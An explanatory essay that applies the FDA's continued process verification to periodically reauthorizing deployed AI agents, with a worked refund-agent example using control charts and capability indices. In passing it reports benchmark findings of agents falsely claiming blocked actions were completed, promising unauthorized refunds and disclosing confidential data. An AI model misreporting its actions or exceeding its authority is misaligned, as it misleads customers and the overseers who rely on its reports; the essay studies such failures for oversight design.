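# Periodic reauthorization of deployed AI agents on the model of continued process verification

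## The recurring decision to keep an agent deployed

Periodic reauthorization means deciding again, at intervals and after significant changes, whether to keep a deployed AI agent in use. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can write text and also act through tools, for example by editing a database or sending a payment. A lab typically approves an agent based on tests it ran before release. As the agent, its tools, its users and its surroundings change, those tests describe the current system less accurately. Drug manufacturers face a similar problem with their production lines. Under *Process Validation* (2011), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for as long as a production line runs, a manufacturer should keep showing that it remains under control. The agency calls this continued process verification.

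As of early December 2026, no AI lab appears to run a program called periodic reauthorization or continued process verification for its agents, but some labs and vendors have parts of one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes periodic Risk Reports, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises its customers to grade changes to an agent by risk. The nearest published proposal, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), describes a prototype tested only on simulated trading. The case for applying the drug makers' method to agents still rests mostly on argument.

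### How an approval goes stale

A lab might run a support agent for an online retailer to read customers' messages, look up orders and issue refunds. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated graders for agents, lists rules for such an agent: it must verify who the customer is, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorized amount, and escalate the case if the customer does not qualify. Suppose that in March the lab runs the agent through several hundred simulated requests, finds that it almost always follows the rules, and approves it. By September, the March results may be only weak evidence that the agent still follows them.

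The lab may have replaced the underlying model. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as agents inside simulated companies, with three attempts at each of 41 tasks. Six tasks concerned refunds and order support. In one, a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer, and the agent commits a violation if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request to the finance department. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in its 18 runs of these six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18. Over all 41 tasks, both models had a violation rate of 22%. The exact refund rates mean little, because 18 runs are few and they repeat only six situations. But a gap this wide between models with the same overall rate is reason enough not to apply the March results to a new model. A later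 model in the same family is not guaranteed to do better either. Claude Sonnet 5 committed violations in 51% of answered runs, compared with 48% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lab may instead have kept the model and changed its tools or permissions. In another of the refund tasks, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue one, so the agent should not confirm it. If the retailer adds a credit tool in June, the agent should issue the credit and confirm it, but the March test would mark that reply wrong. Permissions can also widen without a new tool. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). Raising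 the refund cap from $100 to $500 widens the action-space, which makes mistakes more expensive. Dropping a rule that an employee must approve each refund increases the agent's autonomy, which makes mistakes harder to catch.

Sometimes an agent's circumstances change while the agent stays the same. The retailer starts selling to businesses, whose staff ask about contracts as well as refunds, or people share a phrasing online that tends to get refunds approved. Good conduct on the old tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had been faultless on refunds, committed violations in 12 of 36 runs on tasks that involved confidential fields or documents with misleading text planted in them. Claude Opus 5.5, which had done so poorly on refunds, committed violations in only 3 of 36. Shajari describes a similar case, in which a firm approves a trading agent under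 certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false even though the model, strategy, tools and credentials haven't changed. In Shajari's terms, the old test results are still valid but no longer applicable.

The tests may also be faulty. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks often used to test agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, dropped 24 of its 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks. By contrast, a correction by Sadon and colleagues made a model's results worse. After a first version of their results, they settled how to grade some unclear cases and applied the new rules to every model, which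 raised the violation rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%. A lab with a limit of 20% would have passed that model under the old rules and failed it under the new ones, on the same runs.

### What the lab approves

An *agent configuration* is everything that determines how a deployed agent acts: model version, instructions, tools, memory, permissions and serving software. Serving software is included because a lab that changes only how it serves a model may change what the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it, and agents still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. The paper lists rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers among the possible causes.

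An *approved envelope* is the written set of tasks, permissions, conditions and behavioral limits for which the lab approved a configuration. For the refund agent it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the envelope | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Refund requests from consumers about orders on the retailer's own site |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $100 per order, to the original payment method, within 30 days of delivery |
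| Conditions | Customer has logged in; refund policy is the March version; an employee is on duty to take escalated cases |
| Behavioral limits | Wrong refunds in at most 5 of 1,000 cases; false statements to customers in at most 10 of 1,000; no disclosure of another customer's data; correct resolution of at least 85% of cases |

A new model or tool changes the agent's configuration. A new kind of customer leaves the configuration the same but takes the agent outside its approved tasks or conditions. An error in the tests changes neither the configuration nor the tasks and conditions, but it removes some of the evidence that the agent stays within its limits.

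Permissions belong in the envelope because software can enforce them whatever the model outputs. A payment system, for example, can reject anything over $100. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds only for one customer, within a set amount and time window, so that when a step fails, its attempts to recover cannot spread to other accounts.

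Even within the cap, the agent can pay $80 to someone who was owed nothing, or tell a customer that a refund went through when it did not. Sadon and colleagues found that false claims about actions or records were the most common violation, occurring in 290 of 918 violating runs. In a typical case, the system blocked a change and the agent then reported it as done, which would have misled a real customer even though the access control worked. The lab has to measure how often such failures happen and set a limit on the rate. It still needs the cap, because an agent that errs only once in 10,000 cases could err by $50,000 in that one case.

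Behavioral limits have to cover how bad the failures are as well as how often they occur. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where P is the share of tasks with a violation and E is the average severity of those violations, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of cases scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits high-severity violations in 1% of cases scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 too. No retailer would treat an occasional procedural slip and an occasional leak of a stranger's data as equivalent, so an envelope does better with separate limits. Rabanser and colleagues likewise report the two components separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that it cannot hide rare, severe failures. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges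 and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

The table includes a requirement to correctly resolve 85% of cases because an agent could otherwise keep its violation rate low by doing very little. In the test by Sadon and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates, at 23%, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs.

### The decision and its outcomes

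*Reauthorization* is a recorded decision, by a named person or body, that a deployed agent may continue, may continue with less authority, or must stop. If the evidence still supports the whole envelope, the lab renews it. If errors cluster in one type of case, such as partly returned orders, the lab can narrow the envelope by sending those cases to an employee. If nobody yet understands a problem, the lab can suspend the approval, so that the agent stops issuing refunds while people investigate. The approval can resume afterwards. Withdrawal ends the approval, and the agent can come back only through a new one.

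Widening an agent's envelope requires fresh tests, much as a first approval does, so it should not be one of these outcomes. An agent that has never issued a refund above $100, for example, has no record with larger ones. Shajari allows an agent's authority to grow as well as shrink, but only on new evidence and below a ceiling that the person or organization behind the agent has set.

### Dates, events and monitoring

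*Continuous monitoring* records each refund, each rejection by the payment system, and a graded sample of conversations while the agent runs. It can raise an alarm or halt a transaction, but somebody still has to decide whether the approval should stand. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so software does most of the monitoring and people handle a smaller share, weighted towards riskier cases.

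An *event-triggered review* begins when something specific happens. IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger: technical (a model update, a modified tool), environmental (a shift in the domain or the business), performance (anomalous or degraded behavior) and regulatory (new compliance requirements). These events need different amounts of review. AWS places minor changes to prompt wording in its lowest tier, which requires only automated checks. A new tool integration also requires peer review, and a change of model or an increase in autonomy counts as high risk. The lowest tier is for edits too small to alter behavior materially, but it may be hard to know in advance which edits those are. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased tasks without changing their meaning, many models did noticeably worse. The finding bears on the AWS tiers only indirectly, because the study did not rephrase an operator's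 standing instructions. It is still a reason to base the level of review on test results rather than on the editor's impression of how small the edit was.

A *scheduled review* takes place on a fixed date whether or not anything has gone wrong. It can catch changes that set off no trigger, such as twenty small prompt edits that each passed their checks, or a customer base that changed by one percent a week. It is also a natural time to ask whether the monitoring measures the right things. There is no agreed answer on how often to hold one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops and a literature review at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several open questions, including how often to re-evaluate a deployed system, what should trigger a re-evaluation, and whether to schedule re-evaluations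 by date or in response to events. For the refund agent, it seems sensible to use both, since scheduled reviews are slow to catch a model update and triggers can miss gradual drift.

### What happens if nobody decides

An approval also needs a rule for what happens if the review falls due and no one has made a decision. If the approval lapses unless renewed, the lab has to show that the agent still behaves acceptably, whereas if it stands until revoked, a critic has to show that the agent does not. The difference matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the refund agent's logging breaks in August, and by September nobody knows how often it pays the wrong amount. The agent stops under the first rule, because the lab cannot show that it behaves acceptably, and keeps running under the second, because nobody can show that it does not. Outside critics are badly placed to get the evidence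 they would need. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

The EU's pharmaceutical reform removes the default five-year limit on a medicine's first marketing authorization, according to a briefing on JD Supra, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says authorizations will be valid indefinitely by default. Eunews (2026) reports that the agency can still limit their duration for safety reasons. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected final adoption in autumn 2026 and the new regulation to apply from 2028. The reform spares companies and regulators the burden of periodic reviews, which tend to become paperwork when nearly all of them end in renewal. But a medicine's formula normally stays fixed unless its maker applies to change it, and an EMA committee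 monitors the safety of medicines already on sale. The argument for dropping renewals is much weaker for an AI agent, whose configuration may change every few weeks.

Once people depend on an agent, letting its authorization lapse can harm them. An overdue review could leave thousands of customers without refunds, and that prospect will push the reviewer to sign. A partial lapse avoids most of this problem. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a scheme for robots in which an authorization that fails its maintenance conditions goes into suspension and drops one level of autonomy without waiting for a human decision. For the refund agent, a missed renewal could mean that it keeps preparing refunds but an employee has to approve each one. Customers then still get their money, and the lab's delay creates extra work for its own staff.

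### Why drug manufacturing is a plausible model

Drug makers cannot test everything they sell, because many tests destroy the tablet or vial, and a sample that passes leaves most of the batch unexamined. GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) recounts how a series of contaminations in bottles of injectable fluid in the 1970s led regulators and manufacturers to pay more attention to the process itself. By 2008, the FDA's draft *Guidance for Industry* on process validation included the principle that inspecting and testing the product is not enough, and that a manufacturer has to design quality in and control each step. The comparison with agents is imperfect, since customers try to talk an agent into refunds and raw materials do nothing similar. But the lab also cannot check everything. It can log every conversation but cannot have a person judge each one, its tests cover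 a small fraction of what customers will write, and the same message may get different replies on different days. Its confidence in future refunds therefore has to rest on evidence about the process that produces them, namely whether the running configuration is the one it tested, whether error rates hold steady, and whether someone investigates when they change.

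## Continued process verification in drug manufacturing

For decades, most drug makers treated validation as a test that a production line had to pass once, before the company sold its first batch. The FDA had never defined validation so narrowly, and its 2011 guidance made that clear.

### From three good batches to three stages

The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) defined validation as documented evidence that gives a high degree of assurance that a process will consistently make a product that meets its specifications. The agency expected a manufacturer to write a protocol in advance, run the process under the conditions most likely to make it fail, and repeat the runs a "sufficient number" of times to show how much they varied. It did not say how many runs were sufficient. The number three appears only in a footnote, which quotes a 1981 industry guideline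 on sterilizing medical devices with ethylene oxide.

The industry settled on three qualification runs anyway. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Risk-Based Thinking in Process Validation* (2011) describes the three runs as the one element of validation that had stayed the same for 40 years, although practice varied somewhat more before 1987.

Three good batches by themselves are weak evidence that a process is reliable. A process that spoils one batch in five has about an even chance of producing three good ones in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one batch in 20 fails, a manufacturer would need 59 successes without a failure. Few companies could make 59 batches before selling any, and the Pharmaceutical Technology article argued that requiring statistical significance would burden manufacturers unreasonably. These calculations count each batch only as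 a pass or a fail. A manufacturer learns more from three batches if it measures each batch's strength and knows from development what makes strength vary.

In its 1987 guideline, the FDA already wanted manufacturers to revalidate after any change in formulation, equipment, process or packaging that could affect the product. It gave the example of a firm that replaces one type of granulation blender with another, assumes the two work alike and keeps the old mixing times. If the new blender mixes less evenly, some tablets may end up with significantly more drug than others. The agency also preferred measurements to pass/fail tests, because measurements can show that a process is getting worse while every batch still passes.

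In 2011 the FDA replaced the guideline and divided validation into three stages.

In stage 1, *process design*, the manufacturer works out how to make the drug and how to control what varies. Experiments that change several inputs together can show how inputs such as moisture and mixing time interact. The manufacturer generally doesn't yet know how much its materials, staff and equipment will vary in commercial production.

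In stage 2, *process qualification*, the manufacturer checks the building and equipment and then makes commercial batches. Its ordinary staff run the process under ordinary conditions, but they take more samples than they will later. In a final report, the manufacturer must state whether the process is in a state of control and, if not, what must happen before anyone can conclude that it is. The FDA does not specify how many batches are needed.

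Stage 3, *continued process verification*, aims to provide continual assurance that the process remains in a state of control during routine production. A process is in this state when its controls consistently assure continued performance and quality. The FDA takes this definition from ICH Q10, a guideline by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry align drug rules across countries. ICH Q10 also describes the company-wide quality system that stage 3 depends on, which combines monitoring, corrective action, change management and review by senior managers.

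The 2011 guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But validation is a legal requirement. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker does not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can find a fault in the drug itself.

### Collecting the data

Stage 3 starts with a plan. The FDA recommends that a statistician, or someone with adequate training in statistical process control, decide which data to collect and how to judge whether the process is stable and capable. A process is stable if its results vary only within a predictable range, and capable if that range fits inside the specification. In training slides from 2023, the FDA also includes in the plan how often to report and how to respond to results that break a trend. Deciding the response in advance makes an inconvenient result harder to explain away.

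The manufacturer then collects data on incoming materials, the product at intermediate steps and the finished product, and trained staff look for trends. Data on the materials help explain changes in the finished product. For example, if tablets begin to dissolve more slowly in the month a new supplier's powder arrives, staff know to check the powder first.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep sampling at the heavier stage 2 level until they have enough data to estimate how much the process varies, because they need that estimate to decide how many samples to take routinely. The agency sets no fixed period, because the right one depends on production volume, the complexity of the process and experience with similar products. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be having people grade many more conversations in the first weeks after release than they do later.

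Manufacturers also set *alert limits* and *action limits*. Crossing an alert limit is an early warning, while crossing an action limit, which lies farther from the target, requires a response. In an invented example, a dryer should run at 60°C, and tablets come out sound between 50°C and 70°C. The plant sets alert limits at 57°C and 63°C and action limits at 55°C and 65°C. At 64°C somebody checks the dryer. At 66°C staff record a departure from the approved conditions and look for the cause, although the tablets are probably still sound. The margin gives them time to fix the dryer before they have to throw a batch away.

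### Overreacting and missing real change

The FDA wants a manufacturer's procedures to guard against overreacting to individual events and also against failing to detect unintended variation.

Adjusting a stable process in response to chance variation can make it worse. Suppose a tablet press has a target weight of 500 mg, and batch averages vary a little by chance. One batch averages 503 mg, so the operator turns the press down by 3 mg. If the extra 3 mg was chance, the press now centers on 497 mg. If the operator does this after every batch, each batch is off target by its own random error minus the previous batch's. The variance of the batch averages is then double what it would be if the operator left the press alone, and the standard deviation is about 41% higher.

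Real change can be just as easy to miss. If the average weight falls by half a milligram per batch, no single batch looks odd, but after 20 batches the tablets are 10 mg too light. Tighter limits would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms and needless corrections, while looser limits would do the opposite. The manufacturer can reduce both missed drift and false alarms only with better information, which may mean more samples, more precise measurements or rules based on several batches in a row. Manufacturers usually use control charts, which plot results in order against limits calculated from past data.

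### Who reviews the evidence

A drug maker's *quality unit* has the authority to approve or reject the production department's work. It reviews the stage 3 data, and the FDA recommends that it meet periodically with production staff to discuss trends and coordinate corrections. Staff with production targets therefore do not decide alone whether a worrying trend matters.

The evidence extends beyond planned measurements. The FDA lists complaints about defects, results outside specification, deviation reports, unusual yields and reports of harm to patients, and it wants companies to encourage line operators to pass on what they notice. Two cases in the FDA's 1987 guideline show how complaints can reveal faults that a company's own checks miss. A maker of heart valves learned from complaints that the valves' support structure was fracturing in use. The valves had met every specification for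 material and dimensions, but machining had left microscopic scratches that weakened the metal. A maker of insulin syringes recalled its product after complaints of clogged needles. Silicone oil, used as a lubricant in production, had blocked them, although visual inspection had suggested that the cleaning step worked.

When staff depart from written production procedures, US regulations require them to record and justify the *deviation*. If a batch fails its specification or shows an unexplained discrepancy, the manufacturer must investigate, even if it has already shipped the batch. It must also consider whether the same fault affected other batches. During stage 2, the FDA wants staff to have a documented scientific reason for setting aside an awkward result.

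### Changing the process

A process may change because stage 3 data suggest a better way to run it, or because suppliers or equipment change. Under *change control*, staff describe and justify the planned change, plan how to carry it out, and get the quality unit's approval before making it. They also decide how much of the earlier validation to repeat. A new formula may need new design experiments in stage 1. A different type of blender may need only new qualification work in stage 2, and an identical spare part may only need to be recorded.

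The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of the authorities that inspect drug factories, adds a check after the change. Under its *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), the quality unit helps approve every change, and the company separately approves the decision to proceed, the completed work and, where needed, a check that the change had the intended effect. In one example, a company strengthens its checks after a complaint that a pack lacked its leaflet, then reviews six months of process data and new complaints to see whether the fix worked. PIC/S also treats repeated deadline extensions as a possible sign of poor control or too few resources.

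Some changes also need a regulator's involvement. US rules classify changes to an approved drug by their potential effect on quality. A company needs FDA approval before it sells a product with a major change. It notifies the agency of moderate changes around the time it makes them, and lists minor changes in an annual report. These categories are general, which leaves room for disagreement about where a particular change belongs, and they make little allowance for a company that understands its process unusually well.

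ICH Q12, a guideline adopted in 2019, lets the company and the regulator settle much of this in advance. The company proposes a list of *established conditions*, the features of the product, process and controls needed to assure quality. For each one, it proposes how it would report a change. Once the regulator agrees, the company reports changes to these conditions as agreed and handles other changes within its own quality system. If experiments show that a tablet's hardness depends heavily on compression force and hardly at all on mixing speed, the permitted range of force could become an established condition that needs prior approval to change. The company could adjust the mixing speed on its own authority.

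A company can also agree with the regulator on a protocol for one specific future change, such as adding a second production site. The protocol sets out the tests the company will run and the results it must obtain. If the tests produce those results, the company can usually report the change through a quicker route. The FDA's advance change plans for AI medical devices use a similar idea. According to *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a review by members of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, a growing number of new products use ICH Q12, but they remain a small share of approvals worldwide.

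### Reviews on a schedule

Drug manufacturers still conduct scheduled reviews alongside continual monitoring. A US regulation, 21 CFR 211.180(e), requires a manufacturer to evaluate the quality of each drug product at least once a year and determine whether its specifications, production or controls need to change. This *annual product review* covers approved and rejected batches, complaints, recalls and investigations. The company can use it to connect events that different departments handled separately, such as a run of low yields in spring and a cluster of complaints in autumn.

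The FDA recommends that manufacturers periodically assess whether equipment and facilities need requalification and how extensive it should be. Its 2023 slides tie the frequency to how critical the system is. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the validation section of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, requires a company that requalifies equipment at a set interval to justify the interval and consider whether small changes have added up.

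The gauges a company relies on between reviews may be inadequate. The FDA's 1987 guideline describes a firm that made a skin solution with purified water from a deionizer. The firm decided when to clean the deionizer by checking its built-in indicator, which measured electrical conductivity. Microorganisms tend to build up in deionizers, but conductivity readings don't detect them, and the product became contaminated with a pathogen.

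In Europe, stage 3 is called *ongoing process verification*. Under Annex 15, the manufacturer follows an approved protocol, writes a report, uses statistics where appropriate and periodically reconsiders how much to monitor and how often. The similar term *continuous process verification* refers instead to a way of doing the initial validation, in which the manufacturer monitors and evaluates the process continuously rather than relying on a set of test batches. PIC/S abbreviates that method as CPV, so it can be confused with the FDA's stage 3.

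PIC/S states that ongoing verification has replaced periodic revalidation. A manufacturer therefore does not have to repeat its qualification batches just because several years have passed. Instead, it monitors the process and normally reports at least once a year on whether the process is still in a state of control. PIC/S allows a longer interval for products that are made infrequently or whose processes drift slowly, and considers a shorter one justified for high-volume products, severe defects or a worrying recent trend.

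The conclusion of such a report is the closest counterpart in drug manufacturing to a reauthorization decision, but it does not renew the drug's approval. In the United States, a company that skips its annual review violates the regulations and risks enforcement, though the approval does not lapse as a result.

European rules have moved away from the three-batch standard more slowly. The European Commission requires each manufacturer to justify its own number of batches, but under Annex 15 a minimum of three consecutive batches is generally acceptable. PIC/S now describes that wording as transitory. *PIC/S updates guideline on process qualification and validation studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the new PIC/S document drops the old three-batch requirement. An FDA official co-chaired the document's working group.

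The EMA is also revising Annex 15 in response to a contamination problem. In mid-2018 regulators discovered N-nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes probable carcinogens, in sartans, a common type of blood-pressure drug. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) attributes the problem partly to makers of the active ingredients who learned too little about their processes during development and did not investigate quality problems adequately. Trending could not have revealed the impurity because nobody was measuring it. The EMA proposes to make Annex 15 mandatory for makers of active ingredients, for whom it is now optional. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA: Revision of Annex 15 Delayed*, the agency plans a first draft for December 2026 and a final text for April 2028.

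### A tablet maker's program in numbers

*A Case for Stage 3 Continued Process Verification* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2014), by two employees of the Canadian drug maker Apotex, describes how to run stage 3 for tablets in two phases. In stage 3A, after a new product launches, staff take extra samples from a predetermined number of consecutive batches. They then calculate a capability index called Ppk, which is the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. If Ppk is below 1.0, their report has to discuss what to change.

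The article gives the program's rules but no batch results, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose each batch's strength must lie between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label, a range the FDA uses in its 2023 slides. The first 30 batches average 99%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Ppk is (99 − 90) / (3 × 2) = 1.5, which is above 1.0. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, it would be 9 / 10.5 = 0.86, and staff would have to consider improvements.

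Stage 3B is routine monitoring for the rest of the product's life. Staff calculate control limits from the data gathered so far. Limits set three standard deviations from the average, a common choice, are 93% and 105% in this example. The program also has out-of-trend limits between the control limits and the specification, shown in the table as 91% and 109%.

| Strength of the next batch | Where it falls | Response under the program |
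|---|---|---|
| 97% | Within the control limits | Keep monitoring |
| 92% | Outside the control limits, within the out-of-trend limits | Give a scientific reason for continuing, request a change or start an improvement project |
| 90.5% | Out of trend, still within specification | Investigate |
| 89% | Outside specification | Investigate |

A result of 92% gets attention without automatically setting off a full investigation, which is one way to avoid overreacting.

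The record also affects how much work a later change requires. At Apotex, a product with a poor capability score may need more batches and more samples when the company revalidates it. When a change carries little risk and the record is good, staff might make three batches each of the highest and lowest strengths and one of each strength in between. For a tablet in five strengths, that is 9 batches instead of the 15 needed to make three of each. The company still does not sell batches from the changed process until it completes stage 2 for the change.

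The Pharma Manufacturing article mistakenly treats a Ppk above 1.0 as a sign of statistical control. Suppose strength falls steadily from 101% to 97% over 30 batches, with random variation of about 1 point around the trend. Ppk would be nearly 2 even though the process is drifting. Ppk does not depend on the order of the batches, so staff need to establish that the process is stable before they can learn much about future batches from Ppk.

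### What the record shows

The FDA can enforce these requirements. Its *CPG Sec. 490.100 Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products* instructs inspectors to recommend regulatory action if they find significant deficiencies in the validation of a new product already on sale. The options include seizing batches and seeking a court injunction.

The FDA's warning letters suggest that it takes stage 3 seriously. *What does "State of Control" mean for the FDA?*, an article from a training provider, reports that the FDA asks for proof of a state of control in almost every warning letter that cites 21 CFR 211.100, the rule on written production procedures. In one case, the agency criticized a Korean manufacturer for failing to validate its over-the-counter drugs. But the FDA sends warning letters to companies after finding serious violations, so the letters cannot show how many other companies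 run a sound program.

The ISPE review, the broadest account of adoption, collects the views of the society's process validation team more than a decade after the guidance. Some early adopters routinely run all three stages, while other companies do the minimum they think inspectors will accept. Many markets still expect three batches, so companies that sell globally often do extra development work to avoid making more than three. Most postpone statistical analysis of variation between batches until stage 3.

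The team found stage 3 more advanced than the rest of the approach in many organizations. It also found that companies can end up with more data than they can manage if they trend every result without first learning in stage 1 which ones matter. Few process experts are statisticians, and it is even rarer for a statistician to know the process. Some inspectorates are still building the same skills, which the team thinks partly explains why inspectors in some countries have been slower to raise the subject.

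These are practitioners' impressions. The ISPE team gives no survey figures, and the society has an interest in the method's success because it offers a training course and a guide on the subject. The evidence of benefit is even weaker. The Apotex employees list lower quality costs, better control and steadier supply among the advantages, but report no measurements of any of them. A convincing test would compare failed batches, recalls and shortages before and after plants adopted stage 3, or between plants that did and did not adopt it, and neither group offers one. The results of such a test could still mislead, because the companies that adopted the method first were probably better run already.

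## A worked example: capability indices and control charts for one agent

Much the same calculations can be applied to the refund agent as to a batch of tablets. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and the lab is reviewing 30 days of them, or 60,000 conversations. Software logs them all, and people grade a random sample of 200 a day. The traffic and results are made up, but the formulas are the ones factories use.

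The lab tracks two *behavior attributes*, measured properties of the agent's conduct that the lab treats as a drug maker treats a tablet's strength. One is the share of each day's conversations that the agent escalates to an employee, with limits of 5% and 12%. An agent that escalates too little is probably deciding cases it should hand over, and at 12% the retailer's staff already have 240 customers a day to handle. The other is the rate of unauthorized refunds, which are payments to people who had no claim to any money. The envelope allows wrong refunds of all kinds in 5 of 1,000 cases, but the lab sets a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000 conversations for unauthorized refunds because they are the more serious kind.

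### Cp, Cpk and Ppk

The 5% and 12% are *specification limits*, boundaries that follow from what the retailer can tolerate. Over the 30 days the escalation rate averages 8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points from day to day. A *capability index* compares the spread and centering of such results with the specification limits. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines two of them as

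Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min(USL − μ, μ − LSL) / 3σ

where USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation.

For the escalation rate, Cp is (12 − 5) / (6 × 0.8) = 1.46. Cp ignores the average, so it would still be 1.46 if the agent escalated 11% of conversations on average and exceeded the upper limit about one day in ten. Cpk uses the distance from the average to the nearer limit. The nearer limit here is 5%, three points away, so Cpk is 3 / (3 × 0.8) = 1.25. If daily rates follow a normal distribution, about one day in 11,000 will fall outside the limits.

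Ppk, which Apotex uses for its tablets, has the same formula as Cpk but a different estimate of σ. For Cpk, staff estimate σ from short-term variation, such as the differences between neighboring days. For Ppk, they use the standard deviation of all the data together. If the process wanders, Ppk is lower than Cpk, because the short-term differences miss most of the wandering. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, work through 100 measurements of a machined shaft, in 25 groups of four. One group's average fell outside the control limits. Cpk was 1.71, above the car industry's stricter threshold of 1.67, but Ppk was 1.32, just below the looser threshold of 1.33. They recommend Ppk in every case, because customers receive all of the variation. A Ppk well below Cpk points to instability, but *Cpk vs Ppk clearing up the confusion* (Parendo, 2025), which also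 gives 1.33 and 1.67 as the usual minimums, states this backwards. The refund agent example assumes that both estimates of σ are 0.8, so Cpk and Ppk are both 1.25.

An index for a daily rate has two problems that an index for tablets lacks. First, the lab could raise the index to 1.46 by making the agent escalate 8.5% of conversations, midway between the limits, and no customer would be better off. Second, the index depends on traffic. If every conversation had an 8% chance of escalation, the daily rate would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or 0.61 points. At 500 conversations a day, that standard deviation would be 1.21 points. If the retailer's traffic fell to that level and the rest of the variation stayed the same, Cpk would drop from 1.25 to 0.76, even though the agent treated every customer as before. A lab that compares this quarter's index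 with last quarter's should first check whether traffic changed.

### Stability before capability

W. Edwards Deming wrote that "a process has no measurable capability unless it is in statistical control", as Baudin recounts in *Process Capability Indices* (2023). Suppose the refund agent had escalated about 7% of conversations for 15 days and then, after a small prompt edit, about 9% for the next 15. The average would still be 8%. σ might be 0.7 points when estimated from differences between neighboring days, which gives a Cpk of 1.43, but about 1.2 points when estimated from all 30 days together, which gives a Ppk of 0.83. Neither index predicts how the agent will perform next month, because the configuration that escalated 7% is no longer in use and the effect of the next edit is unknown.

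To check stability, the lab draws a control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the average, as with the tablets. This gives limits of 5.6% and 10.4%. A day at 10.8% is within specification but outside the control limits, so somebody should find out what changed. Now suppose the retailer lowers its upper specification limit to 9%. A day at 9.5% is then out of specification but well inside the control limits. Searching that day's logs for a special cause would be a waste of time, because this agent goes above 9% about one day in ten. The lab has to change the agent or persuade the retailer to accept a different limit.

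Results inside the control limits can also reveal a change. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) lists the Western Electric rules of 1958, one of which raises an alarm after eight results in a row on the same side of the average. That rule would very probably catch the jump from 7% to 9%, even though most daily results after the jump lie inside the limits. The paper also gives 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting up a chart, so limits based on 30 days are provisional.

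A bad sampling plan can make an unstable process look stable. Steiner and colleagues describe a cutting tool that wears down until someone replaces it. An inspector who measures parts only right after each replacement will see a stable, capable process, even though the worn tool makes bad parts at the end of every cycle. A lab that audited only weekday mornings could make the same mistake, so the 200 audits are a random sample of the whole day.

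The calculations below assume that the refund agent passes this check, with all 30 days inside the control limits and no runs or trends. They also assume that its tasks stay the same, though in practice they often change. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls fixed baselines useless for groups of agents, which drift naturally as they interact.

### What 30 days can settle

The lab's 1.25 is an estimate from 30 values. For its 95% interval, NIST gives a commonly used approximation:

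Cpk ± 1.96 × √(1/(9n) + Cpk²/(2(n − 1)))

With n = 30, the standard error is 0.175 and the confidence interval for Cpk runs from 0.91 to 1.59. If the lab had required a Cpk of at least 1.33, it could not tell whether the agent met the requirement. About one day in 300 would fall outside the nearer limit if the index were 0.91, and about one in a million if it were 1.59.

Even this interval is somewhat too narrow if the lab estimates σ from differences between neighboring days. That method uses the data less efficiently, and JMP's *Statistical Details for Capability Indices for Normal Distributions* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, assigns it only 0.62 × 29, or 18, degrees of freedom instead of 29. The interval then runs from 0.82 to 1.68. Baudin calculates that the formula also overstates the index, by 2.6% on average for 30 normally distributed values. Correcting for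 this would lower the estimate from 1.25 to about 1.22.

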